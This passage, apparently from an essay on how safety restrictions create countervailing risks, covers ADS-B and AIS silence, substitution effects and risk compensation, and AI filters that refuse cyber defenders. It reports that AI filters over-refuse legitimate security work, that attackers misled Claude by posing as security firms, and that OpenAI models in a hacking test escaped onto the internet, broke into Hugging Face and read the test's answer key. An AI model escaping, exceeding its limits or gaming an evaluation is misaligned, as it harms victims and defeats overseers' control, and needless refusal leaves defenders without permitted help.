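| **Movement** | Position, altitude and speed | Position, course, speed and heading |
| **Other details** | Aircraft's identity | Ship's identity, draught, destination and any hazardous cargo |
| **How often** | At least once a second | Every 2 to 10 seconds under way, usually every 3 minutes at anchor |
| **Who can receive it** | Anyone with a suitable receiver | Anyone with a suitable receiver |

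Hobbyists and companies collect both kinds of signal and publish them on tracking websites, so an attacker doesn't even need a receiver.

Some unwelcome listeners are nonviolent, such as American airports that have used ADS-B data to bill pilots for landing. Ryan's *DeSantis Signs Florida ADS-B Fee Bill* reports that the head of the FAA worries pilots might make unsafe decisions to avoid the charges. Florida has restricted the practice for small private aircraft.

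### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet was transmitting ADS-B Out, but the helicopter was not.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter's brigade told crews on sensitive or classified missions to use older transponder modes instead of ADS-B Out. A transponder is a radio that replies to queries from radar or other aircraft. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, but the brigade counted training flights to mission sites as sensitive.

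The crew therefore had permission not to broadcast, but the helicopter probably could not have done so anyway. The FAA found no ADS-B data from it for the previous two years. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, McKenny (2026), head of the NTSB's helicopter group, attributes this to an incorrect transponder setting. Seven other helicopters in the battalion had not recently transmitted either. The unit was unaware of the problem, which is easy to miss when helicopters normally fly without broadcasting.

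### Would a broadcast have prevented it?

The helicopter's transponder was responding to queries, and McKenny says the lack of ADS-B Out did not affect the altitude information that controllers received. The jet's collision-warning system could also detect the helicopter. But below about 900 feet during descent, that system stops issuing instructions to climb or descend, to avoid too many false alarms near the ground. It only alerts pilots to nearby traffic, about 20 seconds before the closest approach.

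The jet had no ADS-B In receiver, so its pilots could not have received a broadcast directly from the helicopter. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that in NTSB simulations, an alert based on ADS-B could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision. Ground stations can also relay the radar positions of aircraft that answer queries but do not broadcast. A receiver on the jet might have shown the helicopter even with the helicopter's ADS-B Out off, so the missing receiver seems to have mattered more than the missing broadcast.

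The helicopter's crew had a tablet connected to a portable receiver, which could have shown them the jet. Army pilots usually strap these tablets to a thigh, where a pilot looking outside through night-vision goggles can easily miss something on the screen.

The NTSB mainly emphasized other causes. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and the helicopter's crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low. The NTSB listed the limits of both aircraft's warning systems as a contributing factor, but not the helicopter's failure to broadcast.

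Security may have contributed to the crash in another way. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the helicopter route away from the runway's approach path. One member recalled hearing that this was impossible because of security or "continuity of government operations", meaning plans to keep the government working in a catastrophe. The NTSB could not find documents confirming the proposal or the response. If the member remembers correctly, this security decision contributed more directly to the crash than the decision about ADS-B.

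### The security case for silence

The helicopter's battalion supports those continuity plans. If its helicopters always broadcast, an observer could record where they land and which routes they take. Training flights would reveal much of this even with no officials on board, and the information could remain useful for years. Treating some training as sensitive is therefore reasonable.

The exemption was much broader than this argument requires. McKenny points out that crews could not change transponder modes in flight, so they could not broadcast during the parts of a mission that were not sensitive. The exemption also did not hide the helicopter near the airport. For roughly the last nine minutes of the flight, its transponder sent replies that let ground stations calculate its position from the signal's arrival times, and its track appeared in public databases.

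Collision risk is also easier to measure than the risk of attack, because near misses give warning. Investigators counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. An enemy who quietly records flights leaves no such trace, so the absence of known attacks does not prove the danger is negligible.

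### Narrowing the exemption

A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon exempted some military aircraft, and Congress then wrote an exemption into law, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would repeal that provision and allow exemptions only for "sensitive government missions".

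The Pentagon first supported the bill, then withdrew its support just before the House voted in February 2026. Its statement, quoted in Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, cited unresolved costs and "operational security risks" but did not estimate the size of those risks. The bill's sponsors replied that it made exceptions for certain classified flights. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed.

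The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that it would require collision-prevention equipment on military aircraft by 2031, except on fighters, bombers, drones and other special mission aircraft. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* adds that helicopters training around Washington would have to broadcast unless they had a waiver or were on a sensitive mission. The effect would depend largely on who decides what is sensitive. The Army had classed the fatal flight as sensitive, so this wording alone might not have changed anything that night.

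In November 2026, leaders of the transportation committees in both chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that already need ADS-B Out. According to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026), they had not settled the military rules.

Practice has changed faster than the law. In March 2025, the FAA began requiring aircraft near the airport, including military ones, to broadcast with limited exceptions. The Army's investigation, released in October 2026, recommended using ADS-B Out around Washington and the country's busiest airports. The Army also said it was inspecting the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights* that the Army postponed the training flights it had planned to resume around the airport in December 2026.

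Some of the fixes don't reduce secrecy. The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport, and controllers there may no longer rely solely on pilots seeing each other, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). A receiver in a military cockpit also reveals nothing, because it doesn't transmit.

### Warships without AIS

The US Navy faced the same choice after two collisions in 2017. Seven sailors died in June when the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and a container ship collided off Japan, and ten died in August when the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker collided near Singapore. International rules do not require warships to transmit AIS, and the Navy usually kept its transmitters off so that enemies could not track its ships.

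The destroyers' AIS silence was probably not the main cause of either collision. The Navy found that the Fitzgerald's crew had failed to give way and that its supervisors had not used AIS to follow nearby commercial ships. The destroyer could receive those ships' signals without transmitting its own. On the McCain, sailors became confused about which console controlled the steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. An AIS signal would not have restored the steering, though it could have helped the tanker's crew identify the destroyer.

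In September 2017, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, told senators that the Navy had taken a distorted view of secrecy and would turn AIS on in heavy traffic. This reveals little in a crowded strait, where dozens of other crews can already see a destroyer. In the open ocean, an enemy may have no other way to find the ship and a collision is less likely, so keeping AIS off is more useful there.

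### The captain's right to switch off

SOLAS, an international safety treaty, normally requires merchant ships to keep AIS on at all times. But the guidelines of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, let the captain switch it off if transmitting might compromise the ship's safety or security. In 2003, IMO's *Amendments to the Guidelines for the Onboard Operational Use* of AIS extended this exception to cases "where security incidents are imminent".

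To use the exception, the captain must believe there is a danger to the ship, should record the decision and the reason in the logbook, and should turn AIS back on once the danger has passed. In areas where ships have to report to the authorities, the captain should also tell them about the decision, unless doing so would add to the danger. The Army's procedure instead kept a whole class of flights silent by default, whether or not anyone saw a particular threat, and such broad exceptions can easily become routine.

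Captains can also abuse the maritime exception by turning off a ship's transmissions to hide smuggling or illegal fishing. *Regulatory framework for AIS going dark and switching off*, from the marine insurers' association IUMI, describes the legitimate reasons for switching off AIS as "highly limited" and gives hiding from pirates as an example. In Palau International Ship Registry's *The severe risks and repercussions off switching of the AIS*, a security manager at the shipowners' association BIMCO estimates that ships should leave AIS on about 99% of the time.

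### Going dark in the Red Sea

Casual Navigation's *When Can You Switch Off AIS?* explains that anyone, including an attacker, can use a ship's AIS position, course and speed to estimate where it will be in a few hours. If pirates in a small boat first see a large ship when it is 10 nautical miles away and coming towards them at 15 knots, they have 40 minutes to prepare. With a tracking website, they could have days.

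From November 2023, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen's Red Sea coast, attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with missiles, drones and boats. They said they were targeting ships linked to Israel, and later to the United States and Britain. Many captains switched AIS off. Others kept it on and typed messages to the attackers in the destination field, such as "all crew Chinese" or "no link to Israel".

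Switching off its AIS tracking signal could not hide a ship completely. Ships using the southern entrance to the Red Sea have to pass through a strait less than 20 nautical miles wide, so an attacker who knew a ship's last position could guess roughly when it would arrive. The Houthis could also use radar, drones and lookouts. Shipping groups warned captains early in the campaign that switching off AIS made a ship only slightly harder to track and might make it harder for friendly navies to help.

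Captains can also keep AIS on but send less. During the earlier wave of Somali piracy, navies advised captains in the Gulf of Aden to keep transmitting their ship's identity and movements but leave out details such as its cargo and destination. Both friendly warships and pirates could still find the ship. Marine Log reports that the European Union's naval force and NATO still let captains switch AIS off if they thought it made their ship more vulnerable.

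It is hard to tell whether switching off AIS reduced the number of attacks. The Houthis attacked ships with AIS off as well as on, but switching it off may still have helped. Captains with the most reason to expect an attack were more likely to switch it off, which would make doing so look less effective than it was. Analysts usually count traffic from AIS signals, so they have trouble counting the ships that sailed safely with AIS off.

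Evidence about collisions is just as limited. The BIMCO manager says switching off AIS raises the risk, which is plausible, but he gives no collision rate. Suppose one ship in ten stops transmitting but continues to receive, and ships meet at random. In 18% of encounters, one crew can see the other ship on AIS but cannot be seen, and in 1%, neither can see the other. Some of the added risk therefore falls on crews who never chose to stop transmitting. All crews still have radar, lights and lookouts, so extra collisions would be far rarer than these encounters.

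## When people switch to another hazard or take less care

Some side effects of a safety restriction depend on how people respond to it. Users who can no longer get one product may switch to a more dangerous one, attackers may pick an unguarded target, and people who feel protected may take less care. Other side effects, such as a lock jamming or a signal revealing a position, can occur however people respond.

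When users switch, the outcome depends on how many do so and how dangerous the substitute is. Suppose a ban stops everyone from using a product that kills 1 user in 10,000 each year, and the only substitute kills 4 in 10,000. If a quarter of the users switch, as many people die as before. If more than a quarter switch, the ban costs lives. In general:

Break-even share of users who switch = risk of the original ÷ risk of the substitute

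In Graham and Wiener's scheme, this is an offset or a substitution because the same people bear both risks. The substitute does not have to be a physical product. For example, network defenders may turn to an open-weight model when an AI system refuses their requests.

### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while, and some of them drove instead. Driving is much more dangerous than flying the same distance. Gigerenzer (2006) notes in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

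To estimate how many people died as a result, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine a month because crashes had been slightly above that average earlier in 2001. In the 12 months from October 2001, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

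The timing fits Gigerenzer's explanation. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, grew by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001, compared with 1% earlier in the year. The extra driving and the extra crashes both disappeared after 12 months. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effects of anything else unusual about that year, and Gigerenzer did not test whether the increases were statistically significant.

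*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. In 2009, Su and colleagues noted that American driving had long grown by about 2.9% a year, so the growth in late 2001 was normal. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where the attacks took place. They blamed stress, which may have made people drive worse, and reported that police there had issued more citations for drink and drugs.

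Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per person was up 27 miles on the previous year, compared with an average rise of 10 miles in the five years before. Driving rose most in states with many highways and cars, and deaths rose where driving did, whether or not the state was near New York. This pattern makes switching a more likely main explanation than stress, though stress may have contributed.

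*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of Gigerenzer's earlier work, argues that his design could not test his hypothesis, because national totals cannot show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. Statisticians call this mistaken inference from groups to individuals the ecological fallacy.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months, and as many as 2,300 in total.

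People can only switch to the alternatives available to them. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer journeys on the Underground and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads than they expected from earlier years. Cycling in London killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the Underground did. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists (15.4%) were killed or injured than expected. Car casualties did not rise, probably because few people drive to work in central London.

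### Airport baggage screening

These deaths can be attributed to a safety restriction only if new security rules, and not just fear, kept people away from airports. Daniel Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that he and his co-authors could not tell whether fear or the hassle of security had made people drive after the attacks.

In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) separated the effect of baggage screening from the effect of fear of flying. Before September 2001, American airports screened only about 5% of checked bags. Congress ordered them to screen every bag by the end of 2002, and airports started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare airports that had begun screening with airports that had not. A nationwide fear of flying would have affected both.

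Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journey at an airport by about 6% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 11%). The fall was about 9% at the 50 busiest airports, and about 16% on their shorter routes, where driving is a realistic alternative. The number of passengers changing planes at the same airports, who did not have to queue with their bags again, did not fall. Another problem at those airports, such as building work, would probably have deterred both groups. Higher fares or fewer flights could not explain the result either.

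The road deaths are a much rougher estimate. The researchers calculated that screening prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002. Each trip involved an average of 2.7 flights, and their work on the aftermath of the attacks suggested 15 more road deaths for every million fewer passengers boarding a plane:

3.2 million × 2.7 × 15 per million ≈ 129 deaths

This assumes that people who avoided a baggage queue were as likely to drive as people who were afraid to fly. It also applies the 6% fall to every passenger in the quarter, although the researchers treat 33 of the 50 busiest airports as having started screening only on 1 January 2003. The 129 deaths are therefore better understood as the toll from a full quarter of screening at every airport than as an estimate for late 2002.

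Later writers turned the estimate into an annual one. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes analysts who cite the study for 500 or more extra road deaths a year and extend the loss over a decade. The annual figure probably comes from multiplying 129 by four, which gives 516. But the original researchers could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected passengers to return as airports made screening quicker.

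Whether screening was worthwhile depends heavily on how long the effect on road deaths lasted. In 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. If screening led to 516 road deaths every year, it would have to prevent a bombing like that about every six months to offset them. If the effect disappeared after one year, preventing two such bombings in all would be enough.

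### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Some people crushed the pills to get 12 hours' worth of the drug at once, which made addiction and overdose more likely. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pills and sold only a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pills whole could still get the same pain relief. Misuse fell by about 40% over the next four years, so the new pill did reduce the risk it was designed to reduce. But heroin deaths began to climb at about the same time.

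Every state received the new pill at once, so researchers could not compare early and late adopters as they could with airports. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse of the old pill had been most common.

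Before 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards they rose faster in the high-misuse states. The researchers estimate that each percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse could plausibly have fallen by a full percentage point only in Rhode Island and a few other states. In a more typical comparison, a state whose earlier misuse was one standard deviation higher had about 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013.

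Several checks support their explanation. If a broader crackdown on opioids had caused the rise in heroin deaths, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted that rise, but it did not. The result held when they left out Florida, which had closed many clinics that sold opioids freely. They also cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin.

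Alpert and colleagues attribute as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. This figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state exists. They found no detectable change in total overdose deaths, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a rise or a fall. A Cato Institute research brief describes the result more strongly, as heroin deaths replacing opioid deaths one for one.

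In the preprint *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) argue that earlier researchers overlooked the most obvious substitute, generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. In newly released records of every pain pill sold in the United States, OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for its greater strength. Zhang and Guth estimate that generic oxycodone replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities with high OxyContin misuse.

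When they included generic oxycodone in their analysis, exposure to it predicted heroin deaths and earlier OxyContin misuse no longer did. When they left it out, they got the same result as Alpert and colleagues. They also found no significant rise in heroin deaths until 2012, which is late if users had switched directly to heroin in 2010. In their view, the new pill had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or from opioids as a whole.

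Their measure of exposure also has problems. The national survey had no separate question about generic oxycodone, so they combined local sales with state-level answers about Percocet, another oxycodone brand. Sales also include pills that patients took as prescribed. Alpert and colleagues relied on a survey question about misuse of OxyContin by name. The two sides therefore disagree about which drugs users switched to, but neither found that the new pill reduced total overdose deaths in its first few years.

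*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) compared states through 2017 and found that the 2010 reformulation had increased overdose deaths in the longer term, although it could have saved lives by discouraging new users. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had larger increases in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, and their total overdose deaths rose too. Powell and Pacula think that users who switched to heroin helped illegal drug markets grow, and that these markets later brought in fentanyl. This is plausible, but states also diverged for other reasons over those seven years, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the reformulation.

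Making every brand of oxycodone hard to crush would have stopped people from switching to generics but not to heroin. Alpert and colleagues suggest that treating addiction may work better, because someone who no longer wants the drug has no reason to look for a replacement.

### Closing nuclear plants

A country that closes nuclear plants to prevent accidents still needs electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and decided to phase out the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to train a model to predict how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power.

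A 2019 draft of the study estimated that closing the reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution. The published version estimates a total cost of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, most of it from these deaths. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would save lives overall only if they prevented an accident that killed more than 11,000 people every ten years. That calculation leaves out evacuations, contaminated land and nuclear waste, which were also reasons to close the reactors.

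The researchers estimated the 1,100 deaths from the predicted emissions and from other studies of how pollution affects mortality. The phase-out covered all of Germany, so they had no unaffected region to compare with their model. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power. If they are right, keeping the reactors would have left Germany with less renewable energy, and a model that assumes the same wind and solar capacity either way would underestimate how much coal the country would have burned.

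Japan shut down its own reactors after the accident and imported more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the effect on deaths in Japanese cities by comparing regions, since prices rose more in those that had relied heavily on nuclear power. They found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the cities they studied, which contain about 28% of the country's population.

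*Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), a newer study by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, suggests that the government's campaigns to save electricity after the shutdowns also caused summer deaths. The campaigns set different targets in different regions, and deaths rose more where the targets were stricter, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The researchers concluded that the campaigns reduced electricity use mostly through appeals rather than prices. Both effects could be real, but the campaigns were a separate decision, since a government could keep reactors closed without asking elderly people to turn off their air conditioning.

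### Attackers who change targets

Attackers can also switch targets. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Enders and Sandler tested whether terrorists did so after American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973.

They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type. Their method, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of that type and the others, which allows for one type replacing another or both rising together. They also tested whether the level of each type shifted when a new policy began. Hijackings fell after the metal detectors arrived, but other hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, increased. Similarly, when the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell, but assassinations of officials outside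 them rose.

Like Gigerenzer's study, this one depends on a change at a particular date. In February 1973, a month after the screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. Many hijackers had been trying to reach Cuba, so the agreement may account for part of the fall in hijackings. The groups that took hostages elsewhere also had their own political reasons to attack more or less often in the 1970s. Counts of attacks cannot show that a group that would have hijacked a plane kidnapped somebody instead.

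A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley also concluded that metal detectors reduced hijackings and that other attacks increased. But they found only seven reasonably rigorous evaluations of any counterterrorism measure, several of them by Enders and Sandler, so the review is not strong independent confirmation.

Even if attackers switch, the defence may still be worthwhile. An attacker who preferred to hijack a plane must settle for a plan he presumably thought less effective or more difficult. A kidnapping also endangers fewer people than hijacking a full airliner.

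### Taking less care

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels better protected. A driver with a seat belt may drive faster, for example. If protection prevents a share *p* of deaths in dangerous situations, and people get into such situations more often by a share *r*, then:

Deaths with protection ÷ deaths without it = (1 − p) × (1 + r)

According to American government estimates, a seat belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a crash by about 45%. Belted drivers would need to have about 82% more serious crashes to cancel this benefit, since 0.55 × 1.82 is about 1. Pedestrians gain nothing from the driver's belt, so any extra recklessness makes them worse off.

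In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled the benefit of safety equipment by taking less care. Seat belts and other equipment had been required in new American cars since the late 1960s, and engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 on factors such as income, alcohol and young drivers to forecast road deaths in the following years. Actual deaths roughly matched his forecast, as if the equipment had made no difference. Fewer people died inside cars than he forecast, but more pedestrians died.

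His conclusion depends on the forecast being right. If something else raised deaths in the late 1960s, the equipment could have saved many lives without bringing the total below his forecast. When he compared states instead of years, he did not find the same shift from occupants to pedestrians.

Cohen and Einav had a better comparison in 2003 because American states had made seat belt use mandatory at different times. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and others outside them. The belts saved fewer lives than the government had predicted. Risk compensation may be one reason, but the last people to start wearing belts may also differ from those who wore them voluntarily.

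Child-resistant caps led to a similar argument. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that the caps, required on aspirin from 1972, had produced no clear fall in aspirin poisonings. Parents who found the caps difficult sometimes left the bottles open, and he thought the caps had made parents careless with other medicines. He estimated about 3,500 extra poisonings a year from painkillers. But in 2002 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, controlled for the decline in aspirin use and other trends and linked the caps to a 34% fall in children's deaths from aspirin. Both could be partly right, since Viscusi looked at poisonings and Rodgers at deaths, and a cap that a child eventually opens may still limit how many pills the child swallows.

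Most later evidence suggests that risk compensation offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, or is too small to detect. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied professional stock-car racing, where drivers have strong reasons to use any extra margin of safety to go faster. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but fewer were injured overall. A 2019 review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found little evidence that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets.

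Some of the largest effects come from a mixed-reality simulation in which Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller (2020) had people do roofing work while feeling that they were high above the ground. With more fall protection, participants went closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. By these measures, they took up to 55% more risk.

The researchers controlled the amount of protection, so the experiment is good evidence that protection can cause people to take more risk. It is weaker evidence about how much more they would take on a real roof, where they could die and a foreman might be watching. People may also become more or less careless after months with the same equipment. Even if the full 55% carried over to real work, protection that prevented more than about 35% of serious injuries would still reduce them overall. A harness that stays attached should prevent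 much more than that, but one that a worker often unclips might not.

### Which comparisons isolate the cause

The roof experiment and the baggage study show cause and effect more clearly than the other studies, because someone changed the protection or the screening while much else stayed the same. But neither directly measured the harm that matters most. The roof experiment recorded no falls from a real roof, and the airport data show a drop in passengers, not road deaths. Gigerenzer and Peltzman counted real deaths, but had to estimate how many there would have been otherwise.

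| Study | What the researchers compared | What they could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer | Road deaths before and after the attacks | Who would otherwise have flown |
| Blalock and colleagues, on baggage | Airports that started screening at different times | How the missing passengers travelled |
| Alpert and colleagues | States with more and less earlier misuse | Which drug each user switched to |
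| Jarvis and colleagues | Actual power generation and a model's prediction | The deaths from extra pollution |
| Neidell and colleagues | Regions with larger and smaller price rises | Whether those who died had cut their heating |
| Enders and Sandler | Attacks before and after metal detectors | Whether the same groups changed tactics |
| Peltzman | Road deaths and a forecast from earlier years | How carefully people drove |
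| Hasanzadeh and colleagues | Simulated work with more and less protection | Injuries on real roofs |

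## AI safety filters that refuse defenders

People who defend computer networks use AI models to read logs, take apart malicious programs and find weak points before attackers do. The companies that run the most capable models add safety filters to stop criminals from using the models to break into systems. This misuse is the target risk. The countervailing risk is that a filter blocks a defender's request, and an attack succeeds or does more damage as a result.

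### Why attack and defence look alike

Developers build filters in two main ways. In refusal training, they show a model many dangerous requests and adjust its parameters until it usually declines them. A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a request or answer is to be dangerous and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The developer can move the threshold without retraining the main model. Classifiers can protect a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, but not an open-weight model. Users of an open-weight model can also train away its refusals.

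Both methods rely mainly on text, which is a poor guide in security work. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they often write a proof of concept, which is code that shows the flaw can be exploited. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) explains that this code can give attackers a blueprint but also helps security teams understand how to protect their systems. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Defenders also have to repeat the attack after fixing a flaw to check that the fix works.

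Two people might paste the same suspicious code into a chatbot and ask what it does. One found it on her own server, and the other wants to use it on somebody else's. Their requests are identical, so a filter that checks only the text must either allow both or block both. The two people differ in whether they own the server or have permission to test it.

Attackers can claim to have permission just as legitimate users can. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers had used its Claude model in attacks on about 30 organisations. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, the hackers had told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms. Verified access programmes try to solve this problem by checking users' identities outside the conversation.

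### A base-rate example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company receives a million security requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest.

| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 29,970 |
| Allowed | 50 | 969,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The filter classifies 97% of requests correctly, but 97% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so wrongly blocking even a small share of them produces far more refusals than blocking every malicious request would.

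The filter wrongly refuses about 32 requests for every malicious one it stops, but that ratio alone doesn't show whether wrongly refusing requests does more harm than letting malicious ones through. Most false refusals waste a few minutes, and most malicious requests would probably have caused no harm. The total harm depends on the few of each kind that have serious consequences.

Suppose a break-in costs its victim $100,000, and one in ten of the malicious requests the filter stops would otherwise have led to a break-in. The filter then prevents 95 break-ins, which saves $9.5 million. If each false refusal wastes $10 of somebody's time, false refusals waste about $300,000 altogether. The filter is worth having unless they also cause about 92 break-ins, or one for every 326 false refusals. If half the attackers it stops get equally good help elsewhere, one break-in for every 670 or so false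 refusals would cancel the benefit.

A company can reduce false refusals by making its filter less strict. Suppose a looser setting blocks 80% of malicious requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones, or 800 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. The stricter setting catches another 150 malicious requests but blocks another 24,975 legitimate ones, about 167 for each extra catch. The stricter setting's overall average of 32 legitimate requests blocked per malicious request caught greatly understates this ratio.

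A refusal rate per request also understates how often an investigation meets at least one refusal. If an investigation involved 50 requests, each with an independent 3% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be 78%. In practice, refusals probably cluster, because someone studying malicious code sends one suspicious request after another.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets that people share. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of its network and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

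The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. To work out what had happened, the security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours and estimated that such work would usually take days. That comparison shows how useful AI was, but not how much time they lost to the refusals. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company, which would have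 been a reason to choose it even without the refusals.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it. The following week, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for a test of their hacking ability. The models escaped onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and read the test's answer key, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several later disclosures of AI agents going beyond their limits.

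Hugging Face had pointed out that no usage policy bound the attacker, while filters blocked its own investigation. This was true, but OpenAI had, unusually, relaxed the model's refusals on purpose, so the breach does not show that a criminal could have done the same with the public version. It is better evidence of how filters affect defenders, because the models that refused Hugging Face were ordinary commercial products.

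The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to prepare before an attack begins by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that American restrictions on security work could drive customers to Chinese competitors.

### The OpenCode attack

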